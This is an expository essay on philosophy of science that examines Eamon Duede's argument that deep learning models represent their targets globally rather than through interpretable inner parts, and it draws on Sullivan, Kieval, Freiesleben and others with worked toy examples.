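# Eamon Duede on Whether Deep Learning Models Represent the World

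## Two senses of "representation" and the question Duede asks

Deep learning models are neural networks with several layers of calculation. Computer scientists train them on examples until they turn inputs into useful outputs. Many sciences now use them to make predictions. Buijsman and Durán, in *Epistemic Implications of Machine Learning Models in Science*, pick out AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, as a particular success. Philosophers of science have long asked how older kinds of scientific model, such as equations, scale models and simulations, represent the systems they are about, which they call the models' targets. They can now also ask whether a network that predicts something about the world represents it, and in what sense.

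Eamon Duede is an assistant professor of philosophy at Purdue University and also has a post in the data science division of Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre. His doctorate, from the University of Chicago, is in philosophy and in the conceptual and historical study of science. He works mainly on how artificial intelligence bears on scientific knowledge.

People who work with networks routinely call them "representations". In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) argues that this usage conflates two ideas, one functional and one relational. He posted the paper as a preprint on 21 March 2023 and replaced it with a rewritten version on 23 March 2025; the preprint record lists no journal or book. In 2023 he argued that networks do represent their targets in the relational sense, but as highly idealized models, which leave out or distort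 most features of those targets. In 2025 he kept the claim that networks represent, but argued that we have in general no good reason to believe they are "locally semantically decomposable", meaning that they divide into stable parts which each represent some aspect of the target.

### How a network computes

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, gives the most austere description of a network. From a certain vantage point it is nothing but a function f_θ(x) of some data x, with adjustable parameters θ, and its "learning" is nothing but a step-by-step procedure for fitting those parameters to data. The function is a chain of simpler functions, the layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by weights, adds constants, and puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function σ:

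h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on up to the output ŷ.

The h's in the middle are the activations of the network's hidden units. Training starts from roughly random weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, for instance by averaging (ŷ − y)² over the training examples. The training program calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

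A stairwell lamp with a switch at each end of the stairs makes a small example. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. No weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ fits the lamp's behaviour, because if each switch on its own raises the sum from 0 to 1, both together raise it to 2, and the right answer is 0. Two hidden units solve the problem:

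a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), ŷ = a − 2b.

With one switch up, a is 1 and b is 0, so the output is 1. With both up, a is 2 and b is 1, so the output is 0. With both down, a, b and the output are all 0.

The hidden layer turns the switch positions into new quantities, and a weighted sum of these gives the right answer. Engineers call the new quantities a "representation" of the input. They speak of "representation learning" because training finds the useful quantities, which programmers used to work out by hand. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede calls what the layers do to the data a "learned transformation", a term that leaves open whether anything in the layers stands for anything in the world.

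### The functional sense

An inner state is a representation in the functional sense if it counts as one because of the role it plays in producing behaviour or output. This is roughly how neuroscientists talk about brains. In *The physics of representation*, Poldrack (2020) notes that neuroscientists use the concept widely and without controversy, while philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists dispute it heavily. He also connects the neuroscientists' concept to the one in representation learning. Part of the concept's appeal is explanatory. Cao points out in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?* that talk of representation helps us explain complex behaviour, and that our explanatory goals lead us to attribute representations to animals and machines with sophisticated capacities.

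Philosophers in this tradition have tried to explain what gives an inner state its content. The best known, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske, looked to processes such as learning and evolution. For Millikan, a thing has a "proper function" when its ancestors were selected for certain effects. Roloff summarizes the resulting account of content in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*. Roughly, a mental state that describes the world is about whatever must be true for that state to fulfil its proper function.

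Monkeys, for example, run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau applies Millikan's distinction between the producer of a signal and its consumer, here the monkey that hears the call and reacts. The consumer's behaviour determines the call's content. Running into a tree helps a monkey survive if a leopard is nearby, so the call that triggers this reaction means "leopard".

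### The relational sense

Philosophers of scientific models usually use "representation" in a relational sense, in which a thing represents a target because it stands in some relation to it. They disagree about which relation matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* divides the accounts into two broad families. Substantive accounts require a structural match or a similarity. The strictest requires isomorphism, a one-to-one pairing between the elements of the model and those of the target that preserves the relations among them. Homomorphism relaxes the pairing, so that several elements on one side may share a partner on the other. A similarity account requires only that model and target be alike in the respects that matter. Deflationary and pragmatic accounts emphasize what people do with a model, such as draw inferences from it. Several accounts also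 include denotation, the relation between a name and its bearer, since a user can let a model stand for a target that it hardly resembles.

Whatever the relation, a representation of this kind lets people learn about the target by studying the model, which philosophers call surrogative reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives everyday examples, such as a cardboard model that shows the layout of a palace and a weather map that shows where to expect rain.

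### One hidden unit, two questions

The hidden unit b in the lamp network passes the functional test because, without it, the network would wrongly output 2 when both switches are up.

Whether b represents anything in the lamp's circuit is harder to say. In a common way of wiring such a lamp, two wires run between the switches. Each switch touches one wire or the other, and current flows only when both touch the same wire. The unit b is active when both switches are up, and no current flows in that condition. Perhaps b stands for that condition, or perhaps it only corrects the arithmetic by canceling the surplus in a. Its contribution to the output is the same either way.

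A different pair of hidden units gives exactly the same predictions:

c = max(0, x₁ − x₂), d = max(0, x₂ − x₁), ŷ = c + d.

Here c is 1 exactly when current flows through one of the wires, and d is 1 exactly when it flows through the other. Both networks have a loss of zero, so the training objective does not rank one above the other, and someone who saw only their predictions could not tell them apart. All four hidden units are functional representations, but only c and d have obvious counterparts in the wiring.

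Duede therefore treats the functional question as trivial. Any hidden state that helps produce a network's output qualifies, so the answer is "yes" for practically every network that works, and a scientist learns nothing about the target from it. He regards the relational question as unresolved, and philosophers still disagree about it. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, sets out the sceptical worry that some parts of a network, such as the values of its weights, may be meaningless. If they are, the network's structure seems unable to support inferences about the target.

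A follower of Millikan could object that Duede's functional sense leaves out too much. On Millikan's account, a state's function and its content come together. Training is a little like selection, since weights take the values they do because those values lowered the loss. One could then argue that b has the function of correcting the sum when both switches are up, and therefore represents that condition. If so, a functional account does lead to a claim about the world, and the question is no longer trivial. But this argument also assumes that Millikan's theory of content is right and that training gives functions to single units as well as to whole networks, and both assumptions are open to doubt. Roloff describes a common complaint that such theories cannot account for contents that had no relevance in evolutionary history, and a network given a new kind of input raises a similar problem.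 Cao's title points to another problem, which is whether a model with no history of learning, but otherwise just like a trained one, could have inner representations. Duede's distinction therefore stands, although Millikan's version of the functional sense is richer than his.

### From linear regression to the lattice gas

Duede uses two familiar models to show how much relational representations can differ. One is linear regression. An agronomist might model the yield of a field as

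yield = β₀ + β₁ · rainfall + β₂ · fertilizer + ε.

Each term refers to something in the target. The coefficient β₁ is the expected difference in yield between fields that differ by one unit of rainfall and have the same amount of fertilizer, and ε collects whatever the model leaves out. The model may fit badly, and β₁ may not measure a cause, but it is still clear what each term refers to. This is because the agronomist chose the variables and their arrangement beforehand, whereas nobody chooses what a hidden unit in a network will respond to. The fitting method doesn't explain the difference, since ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression, minimizes a squared error, as network training often does.

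Duede's other model is the lattice gas automaton, which simulates a fluid on a grid. In one standard design, each grid point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves to a neighbouring point, and particles that meet scatter according to fixed rules that conserve their number and total momentum. At least when the flow is slow, the particles' density and velocity, averaged over many points and time steps, closely follow the Navier–Stokes equations, which physicists use to describe the flow of liquids and gases.

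Real water molecules move at a continuous range of speeds in every direction and attract one another electrically, while the automaton's particles all have the same speed, six possible directions and no chemistry. The automaton reproduces the flow because it obeys the same conservation laws as water and its grid is symmetric enough. An earlier design on a square grid lacked that symmetry, so the simulated flow depended on its direction relative to the grid.

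Few philosophers would conclude that the automaton fails to represent a fluid. Frigg and Nguyen (2017) call it a popular myth that a representation must be a mirror image or copy of its object. They recall the satire by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges about cartographers who made a map as large as the country.

The two models fall towards opposite ends of a scale. The regression is a fine-grained model, which means people can systematically interpret most of its parts as standing for parts of the target. Highly idealized models are at the other end and omit or distort most features of the target. In the 2023 version, Duede defines them as models whose parts largely resist such an interpretation. The lattice gas is towards this end, and so is the Ising model, a grid of two-valued sites that physicists use to study magnets and to which Duede also compares networks. A model's place on the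 scale is independent of its accuracy, since a lattice gas can predict a flow very well and a regression with clear terms can predict a harvest very badly.

Duede places trained networks at the idealized end, but they differ greatly from a lattice gas. Physicists wrote the lattice gas's rules and can derive the fluid equations from them, so they know which features of the model matter and why the rest don't. Nobody has a derivation like that for most trained networks.

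### Opacity and indirect arguments

Philosophers call this condition opacity. Buijsman and Durán quote Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that is relevant to knowing its results. Duede's wording is stronger. He writes that it is impossible for people to know all this, a condition Humphreys called "essential" opacity. Better research may remove the ignorance described in Humphreys's basic definition, but an impossibility would permanently limit what anyone could learn by looking inside a network.

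Transparency, the opposite of opacity, also comes in several kinds. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, meaning how the system gets from inputs to outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowledge of what the program did on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

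The engineers who train a network can read the code, which is often short, print out every weight, and record every multiplication in a run. But they usually lack functional transparency, because the code specifies only how to train and run the network, while the procedure that turns inputs into outputs lies in millions or billions of weights that no person wrote. Anyone can work through the lamp network by hand and see what b contributes, but a network of AlphaFold's size is too large for that.

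This affects what kind of argument Duede can give. For the regression, one can argue directly by pointing to a term, naming the variable it stands for, and defending the connection. Nobody can go through an opaque network's parts this way, so he argues indirectly from what people know about how networks are made, how scientists use them, and how better-understood models represent. Such an argument can show that the usual reasons for reading meaning into a network's parts are weak, but it cannot rule out that some networks have parts that match their targets. The lamp network with the units c and d is a small example of such a network.

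## Whether a trained network represents its target as a whole

Duede holds that a trained network does represent its target in the relational sense. His argument in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* concerns only the numbers that go into a network and the numbers that come out:

1. Scientists take the input and output values to denote states of a target.
2. Those values match a data model of the states, which is a cleaned and organized record of measurements.
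3. The network therefore has a target and is a representational model of it.

The lamp network fits this pattern. An input x₁ = 1 denotes that the first switch is up, and an output of 1 denotes that the lamp is on. The data model is a list of four observations, one for each combination of switch positions, and the network's outputs match all four.

The denotation in the first premise comes from the people who use the network. If someone else used the same weights to work out whether two coins had landed on different sides, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the network's target would be the coins. Many models can have different targets in this way. The same exponential curve can describe bacteria in a dish or money in a savings account.

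The second premise raises the question of whether an inaccurate model still represents its target. A weather model that is always ten degrees too warm is still a model of the weather, so an account of representation has to allow for error. If a network needed a good match to have a target at all, an inaccurate network could not misrepresent anything. The argument works better if denotation determines what the network represents and the match determines how well. The drawback is that even an untrained network with random weights then represents something, though very badly, once somebody labels its inputs and outputs.

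What the data model records also matters. If the training answers are doctors' diagnoses, the outputs match those diagnoses, and they match the disease itself only where the doctors were right.

### A lookup table passes the same test

Someone could copy the four observations onto a card and read the lamp's state off it. Its entries denote the same states as the network's inputs and outputs and match the data equally well, so by Duede's argument the card represents the lamp too.

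This point does not depend on size. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* discusses a network for detecting melanoma in photographs of moles. The network takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels. If each pixel has three colour values with 256 levels each, the number of possible images has about 646,000 digits. Nobody could build a table with a row for every possible image, but such a table would always give the same output as the network, and both premises would hold for it.

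A giant table of inputs and outputs can represent a target as a whole, just as the tide tables sailors rely on surely represent the tides. But the giant table has no layers to interpret, which shows how modest Duede's conclusion is. It applies to the function from inputs to outputs, however that function is carried out, so it doesn't support any claim about what a network's layers represent. Duede can welcome this, since he doubts that there is good general reason to make such claims.

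The card causes more trouble for his scale from fine-grained to highly idealized models. Each row stands for one definite state of the switches and the lamp, so the card is fine-grained by Duede's definition. But nobody could learn from it how the wiring works, which shows that a model can have parts with clear meanings and still give very little insight.

Requiring a model to be right about cases missing from the record would exclude a card with only three of the four observations, which has no answer for the fourth. It would not exclude the giant melanoma table, which has rows for photographs that nobody has taken yet and so meets the requirement whenever the network does. The requirement is still reasonable, because agreement with training data is easy to achieve. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, points out that a large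 enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so modellers have to worry about memorization. A network that has only memorized its training data is hardly better than the card.

### What "highly idealized" meant in 2023

In the 2023 version, Duede classed networks as highly idealized models but denied that they are minimal models. A minimal model leaves out nearly everything about its target but still explains some of the target's behaviour, because the missing details make no difference to that behaviour. The lattice gas is a standard example. In Duede's view, networks do not qualify because they fail outside their training distribution, the range and mix of cases that the training data came from.

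A network can be trained to predict how far a stone falls. Without air resistance, the stone falls about 4.9t² metres in t seconds. A network with the same kind of units as the lamp network can only produce straight segments joined end to end. With enough units, it can follow the curve very closely from 0 to 3 seconds, by which time the stone has fallen 44 metres. If the training data stop there and the network's last bend comes at about the same point, its output then rises in a straight line at roughly 29 metres per second. At 6 seconds it predicts about 132 metres, but the stone has fallen about 176.

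Such failures are a weak reason to deny that networks are minimal models, since the lattice gas also stops behaving like a real fluid when the flow is too fast. A better reason is that networks lack a derivation like the one for the lattice gas, so people mostly find a network's limits by testing it.

Another problem with the 2023 definition of "highly idealized" is that it covers models whose parts largely resist interpretation, but a part can lack an interpretation without being idealized. When a textbook problem sets friction to zero, that value can be false only because the term stands for friction. Sullivan, following the philosopher Arnon Levy, accordingly treats idealization as a relation between a model and the world. If the hidden unit b in the lamp network only corrects the arithmetic, it stands for nothing and so distorts nothing, much like the 1 carried in long addition.

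The abstract of the 2025 version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* no longer contains the phrase "highly idealized". The new claim is that we generally have no good reason to believe networks are locally semantically decomposable. This claim does not involve distortion, so it avoids the difficulty.

### The Ising model and "global" representation

The 2025 abstract describes the representational capacity of networks as "largely global". Duede's comparison is with the Ising model of magnetism. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the model as a grid with a small magnetic atom at each point. Each atom points up (σ = +1) or down (σ = −1), and only neighbours interact. The energy of the whole grid is

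H = −J Σ σᵢσⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is a constant, here positive. A pair that points the same way lowers the energy by J, and a pair that points in opposite ways raises it by J. At temperature T, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to e^(−H/T). For one pair on its own, agreement is e^(2J/T) times as likely as disagreement. That is about 7.4 times as likely when T = J, but only 1.2 times when T = 10J.

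On a large flat grid these small preferences add up. Below a critical temperature most atoms point the same way and the grid as a whole is magnetic, while above it the ups and downs cancel out. Hohm (2026, *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*) defines phase transitions like this one as discontinuities that arise as the number of grid points goes to infinity, so strictly speaking no single point or small patch has one. "Global" representation here means that the model matches the behaviour of its target as a whole.

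The match is remarkably good for such a crude model. Quanta Magazine reports that most physicists had accepted the model by 1965, though they wondered how something so unrealistic could get specific numbers right. These numbers are critical exponents, which describe how fast a property changes near the transition. For the magnetization of the flat grid, the exponent is 1/8, so when the gap to the critical temperature shrinks by a factor of 256, the magnetization halves. Ken Wilson explained the model's accuracy in 1971. Near a transition, large islands of aligned atoms form and the details of single atoms stop mattering, so very different substances share the same exponents.

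The Ising model only partly supports Duede's argument. It shows that a model can represent a target well as a whole even though its parts describe the target's parts badly. But it is not an example of a model whose parts describe nothing, because each grid point has an interpretation. In a magnet, a point stands for an atom. When physicists apply the grid to a fluid, "up" stands for a small region full of molecules and "down" for an empty one. The interpretation changes with the target, but it is systematic for any one target. The mathematics can also be broken into simple parts, since the probability of an arrangement is a product of terms that each involve only two neighbours. A typical network has no such systematic interpretation of its parts, and its mathematics does not divide this neatly.

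### Whether representation needs a key

Sullivan comes close to Duede's 2023 position with a different argument. She cites a paper of his on opacity but does not discuss his argument about representation. In her view, networks in science function like highly idealized toy models, such as Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which two kinds of piece sit on a checkerboard and a piece moves when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. Even a weak preference produces a segregated board. Unlike in any real city, moving costs nothing, every empty square is available, and there is no institutional racism.

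Sullivan uses James Nguyen's interpretive account, in which a model represents its target through a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. This lets the board represent a city even though the two have little in common. The board always segregates, and the key turns this into the weaker claim that a city whose residents have such preferences is susceptible to segregation. Nguyen's other example is a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama. It looks less like him than the original does, but anyone who knows how to reverse the colours can learn the same things from it.

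For a network, Sullivan expects the key to have two steps. First, an interpretability method turns the weights into a set of understandable features that contributed to an output. Then a second mapping connects those features to the target, for example through the claim that certain differences in pigmentation may indicate melanoma. Individual weights don't have to mean anything, as long as there is a key for such higher-level facts.

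Sullivan demands more than Duede, who needs only labels for the inputs and outputs. Sullivan also needs facts about how the network gets from one to the other. Duede can answer with his doubts about stable inner parts, which apply to methods that read features off the inner layers. They apply less to methods like SHAP, one of Sullivan's examples, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs without assuming anything about hidden units. For these methods, the second step is the doubtful one, because a network can rely on something unconnected with the disease, such as a doctor's ruler beside a suspicious mole.

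Sullivan grants that toy models are simple and networks are not. The difference matters because anyone can play Schelling's game by hand and see why the board segregates, which makes the key easy to find. To find a network's key, people depend on an interpretability method, which Sullivan notes is itself an idealized model. She also accepts that the right key may be unknown.

For readers who insist on similarity, Sullivan suggests a fallback of setting representation aside and asking whether a network's idealizations fail. One of her examples is that a fully connected network treats its inputs as causally independent. Such a network does not model how one input affects another, though it can learn how inputs combine, as the lamp network does. Where the link between network and target is uncertain, Sullivan thinks scientists get only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how something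 could come about, which can still help them find hypotheses. But she leaves it to later work to explain when an idealization fails, so the fallback can't yet be used to tell good networks from bad ones.

### Models and the predictions they produce

Kieval agrees with Sullivan that interpretation is important, but objects that people who use networks don't interpret them. On substantive accounts, modellers assign parts of a model to features of the target, as the agronomist does with β₁. With a generic network, which has an off-the-shelf design and little built-in theory about the target, modellers run the calculation and read off the result. Kieval argues that studying the network's insides afterwards doesn't solve this problem, because it mainly explains the network and may not give anyone a usable representation of the target.

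Deflationary accounts look easier to satisfy. Kieval tests one by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord, who require scientists to secure five things before they can justify conclusions about a target from a model:

- Derivation: they infer the conclusion from premises that they derive from the model.
- Characterization: they interpret elements of the model in the light of what they know about the target.
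- Relevance: the model, interpreted in this way, can answer their question.
- Measurement: they have sound ways of measuring and of setting the model's parameters.
- No defeaters: no facts refute the conclusion or undercut its support.

Generic networks do not meet the characterization requirement. One could loosen Mauricio Suárez's deflationary account so that any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another counts as representation, but Kieval worries that this would make the concept trivial.

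Kieval does not mention Duede, but the worry applies to Duede's argument, which also does not depend on interpreting a network's parts. Kieval allows that a network produces representations, namely its predictions, but denies that this makes the network itself a representation. Similarly, a kitchen thermometer's reading represents the temperature of a roast, but few people would call the thermometer a model of the roast.

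One reply draws on Duede's first premise. A network's inputs and outputs both denote states of the target, and people can set the inputs to states that have never occurred. A biologist can enter a protein sequence that no organism makes and get a prediction of how it would fold. Scientists ordinarily use a model this way, as a stand-in for its target, although doing so is worthless if the network is wrong about such cases. A thermometer can't be used this way. But the giant lookup table could be, so anyone who thinks it absurd to call the table a model will side with Kieval.

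In a 2025 chapter, *Representation Learning without Representationalism*, Kieval gave a non-representational account of these models. The 2026 paper allows that some networks may represent their targets, namely those whose designers built theory about the target into the architecture. In AlphaFold 2, for example, modified layers impose geometric constraints on the estimated distances between amino acids. One is the triangle inequality, so if A is 5 units from B and B is 4 units from C, A can't be more than 9 units from C. Kieval calls this use of theory "indirect characterization". It gives modellers some reason, though not a conclusive one, to think the network has learned structure that will hold for new cases, even if they can't say what its hidden units stand for.

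It is hard to say which networks meet this condition. Kieval writes that networks represent only when their design encodes such theory, but also that a generic design offers "weaker warrant", which suggests the difference is one of degree. Almost every design encodes some assumption. Convolutional networks, which are common for images, apply the same filters at every position, which makes sense if a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Duede could accept that good constraints make a network more trustworthy without giving up either of his claims. The triangle inequality limits which functions the network can learn, which is evidence about the network as a whole but does not give any hidden unit a meaning.

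### One model or many

Duede, Sullivan and Kieval all treat a trained network as a single model. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn argues that networks often understand a domain through disconnected internal components that each work locally, a view Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A network can fit the same data in many ways. Training usually finds a patchwork of local components first, and once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to unify them. Networks sometimes arrive at one broadly applicable structure, but typically only when something strongly favours simpler solutions and the domain contains a regularity to discover.

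Freeborn's example is modular arithmetic, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 = 2. A network may first memorize sums and later switch to a systematic method. A network that has only memorized 100 of the dial's 144 possible sums has to guess at the other 44, while one that has learned the rule gets them all right.

Freeborn and Duede use "local" differently. For Duede, a local representation is a part of the network that stands for an aspect of the target. Freeborn's local components each work in a limited part of the domain. One component might handle sums up to 12 and another sums above 12, and neither would stand for any part of a clock. Duede can accept such components as functional representations without changing his position. They also do not affect his input-output argument, which does not depend on how a network arrives at its outputs.

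A patchwork network would be more of a problem for the comparison with the Ising model. An Ising grid uses the same rule at every point, and its overall behaviour follows from that rule. In a patchwork network, different mechanisms handle different inputs, so its "global" match with the target is only a collection of local matches. A scientist would have little reason to trust the network on inputs that none of those mechanisms cover.

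## Whether the inner parts of a network represent parts of the target

Engineers often describe single layers or units of a network as representing edges, faces or chemical properties. In the 2025 version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede claims that we generally have no good reason to believe they do. This is a claim about evidence, and it doesn't imply that the layers and units do not represent such things. Similarly, having no good reason to believe that the number of pebbles on a beach is even doesn't give us a reason to believe it is odd.

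### ElemNet and the argument from composition

In the 2023 version of *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede discusses ElemNet, a network that Dipendra Jha and colleagues published in 2018. It predicts a compound's formation enthalpy, which is roughly the heat absorbed or released when the compound forms from its elements. Compounds that release a lot of heat tend to be stable. ElemNet's only input is the proportion of each element (for water, two-thirds hydrogen and one-third oxygen), so it has no information about how the atoms are arranged. The data covered roughly a quarter of a million compounds from the Open Quantum Materials Database, where the enthalpies come from quantum-mechanical calculations, not laboratory measurements.

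ElemNet predicted these values better than earlier methods whose inputs chemists had designed by hand. Jha and colleagues then looked at the activations and saw patterns in early layers that reflected which elements were present and which were chemically alike, and patterns in later layers that reflected how elements combine, such as whether their electric charges balance. They concluded that the network had captured chemical similarities and interactions by itself.

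This is an argument from composition, on which early layers stand for simple things and later layers combine them into complex ones. Nothing in the input marks sodium and potassium as similar, so the patterns are evidence that the network learned their similarity from the data. But if sodium and potassium compounds have similar enthalpies, an accurate network must give them similar outputs, so their activations must become alike at some stage. A cluster of such metals in a layer is therefore only weak evidence that some part of the layer stands for that group.

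### The visual cortex and saliency maps

Duede rejects three defences of the argument from composition. One appeals to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes vision. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel distinguished two types of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Buckner explains in *Empiricism without Magic* that "simple" cells seemed to detect an edge at a particular angle and position, while "complex" cells took input from many simple cells and tolerated shifts in position. Later areas of the cortex respond to shapes and then to whole objects. Convolutional networks have a similar arrangement, so perhaps their units also represent edges, shapes and objects.

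This defence is weak for ElemNet, which resembles the visual cortex only slightly because it is not a convolutional network and its inputs are lists of chemical proportions. Even for image networks, the resemblance does not settle what a unit in a melanoma network stands for in a mole. Buckner argues that convolutional networks depict mechanisms in the mammalian brain, but that would make them models of the brain. Besides, neuroscientists who say that a cell represents an edge usually mean it in the functional sense, and Duede already accepts that hidden units represent in that sense.

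Another defence relies on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to an output. For the simplest kind, a program calculates how much slightly brightening each pixel in turn would change the network's score for "dog", then colours the pixels with the largest effects. If the coloured patch covers the dog's head, a defender may take this as evidence that the network recognizes heads.

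Duede's reply draws on evidence that networks can succeed in ways people do not expect. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, gives the example of a network that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A saliency map may reveal this shortcut by highlighting the snow.

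Brandon Carter and colleagues found a stranger case, which they called overinterpretation. They studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. The networks still made confident predictions when the researchers masked 95% of a picture's 1,024 pixels, leaving about 51 in which people could not make out anything relevant. Networks trained only on such subsets of pixels also classified well, so the subsets do carry information about the classes in this collection.

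This result shows that a network can give a confident, correct answer without relying on anything people would recognize. It does not show that the network ignores the dog's head when the whole picture is available, because the researchers searched for pixels that were sufficient by themselves, and several different sets may be sufficient. Saliency maps are also limited because they describe only the input. A bright patch over the head does not show which hidden units, if any, stand for a head.

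### Composed functions and composed concepts

The remaining defence starts from the fact that a deep layer computes a function composed of simpler ones. If the early functions pick out lines and the later ones arrangements of lines, perhaps the later units stand for concepts composed of the earlier concepts.

In connection with this view, Duede quotes a passage where Buckner describes pixels making up contrasts, contrasts making up lines, and lines and angles making up a triangle. But Buckner presents this as one option among several and says it needs elaboration, because a triangle's lines can have any length and its angles many different sizes.

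Buckner's own account, which he calls "transformational abstraction", focuses on how networks handle such variation. Suppose three neighbouring filters detect vertical edges and output 0, 7 and 0. A "max-pooling" unit passes on the largest value, 7. If the edge moves one place to the right, the filters output 0, 0 and 7, and the pooling unit still passes on 7. After many such steps, two chairs photographed from different angles can produce more similar activations than a chair and a table photographed from the same angle. Buckner does describe later layers as building figures from lines, but a network can become more tolerant of variation in this way without any single unit standing for a leg or a seat. Duede's objection therefore leaves much of his account intact.

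Buckner illustrates filtering by running a picture of Viktor Romanov's painting *21st Century* through a Sobel filter. The filter compares the brightness on either side of each point, so it keeps edges and removes nearly everything else. It responds to changes in brightness, whether they come from a brushstroke, a shadow or the outline of a real object. Anyone who says that the output stands for an object's outline is adding an interpretation, and the fact that functions compose does not justify it.

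Duede also appeals to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a network to make mistakes. In a well-known case that Freiesleben reproduces, noise too faint for people to notice makes a network label a panda as a gibbon. This mistake would be hard to explain if the network's concept of a panda were built from black ears and white fur, because the ears and fur are still in the picture.

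Another explanation of adversarial examples draws on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Freiesleben reports. They concluded in 2019 that networks learn both features that humans use and features that humans don't. For example, sweaters may have a typical fine texture that predicts the class well, although people rely on other cues. A unit that responded to this texture would represent an aspect of its target without matching a human concept. Adversarial examples are therefore stronger evidence that a network's contents differ from ours than that it has no inner contents.

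### Contents spread across many units

Groups of units might have clear contents even if single units do not. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, describes "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Suppose one unit responds to cats and cars, and another to cats and teapots. When both are active, the input is probably a cat. The content of the pair is what the two units' sets have in common. This would store information efficiently, because ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns.

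Duede also rejects this proposal. It assumes that each unit responds to a definite set of things, and there is little evidence for that. Freiesleben discusses activation maximization, a method for generating pictures that activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Researchers applied it to one unit three times with slightly different settings, and people may see cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies in the results. Still, the proposal would support local contents if it were true. Two units that together reliably signalled a cat would be a stable part of the network, even if neither could signal one alone.

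A more radical proposal is that each piece of content is spread over the whole network. Duede replies that any one unit's contribution is then arbitrary, and that changing a single weight changes the representation everywhere.

A small example, which is not Duede's, shows why arbitrary units do not imply that content is absent. Suppose a hidden layer without a nonlinear function holds the number of apples m and the number of pears n in a basket. The output is the price:

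price = 2m + 3n.

Another layer could hold the sum s = m + n and the difference t = m − n instead. The price is then

price = 2.5s − 0.5t,

which is the same function. For four apples and one pear, s is 5 and t is 3, and both formulas give 11. No unit in the second layer holds the number of apples, but anyone can recover it as half the sum of the two units, (s + t)/2 = 4. It also still has the right effect on the output. One more apple raises s and t by 1 each, which raises the price by 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, exactly the price of an apple.

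Duede could answer that many other quantities are just as easy to recover, including meaningless ones such as 5m − 7n. Recovery alone therefore cannot show that the layer stands for the number of apples. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions to each unit. With max(0, x), the unit t would be 0 whenever the basket held more pears than apples, and the number of apples could not be recovered. Units in real networks are therefore less interchangeable than those in the example. But the example shows that a layer can carry content that no single unit carries.

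Duede's claim about single weights is too strong if it refers to activations. In a feed-forward network, the calculation runs only from input to output, so changing a weight cannot affect activations in earlier layers. In the lamp network, changing b's output weight from −2 to −1 doesn't change the activation of either unit, a or b. The network's output changes only when both switches are up, when it wrongly becomes 1.

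The claim is easier to defend on Millikan's theory, in which a signal's content depends partly on its consumer, because later layers consume the output of earlier ones. Changing a weight in a late layer might then change what a unit in an early layer represents, even though the unit's activation stays the same. But Duede is asking about relational representation.

### Looking for human concepts

Freiesleben, who cites Duede and shares many of his doubts, proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a learned concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's role in the prediction. A part can be a combination of units, so the combination (s + t)/2 meets both conditions for the number of apples.

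The case for single units is much weaker. The best-known evidence comes from network dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. People outline things such as airplanes in a set of pictures, and the researchers find the regions where a channel of the network, a group of units that share a filter, is most active. The score is the area where the outlined and active regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Freiesleben objects that the best examples scored only about 30%, and that a score of 4% was enough to count as a match. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared 8 pixels, since 8/192 is slightly over 4%. A score of 30% is a closer match than it sounds, though, because two regions of equal size that each overlap half of the other score only 33%.

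Freiesleben's second condition is harder to meet. In one network, up to 37 units matched the concept "airplane". A follow-up study found that removing units lowered performance on particular classes by about 8% on average, but by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That inference is risky, because if several units do the same job, the network can tolerate losing one of them but not all. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos provide more direct support for his view. They trained networks while controlling how selectively units responded to particular classes, and found that less selective units could even improve performance.

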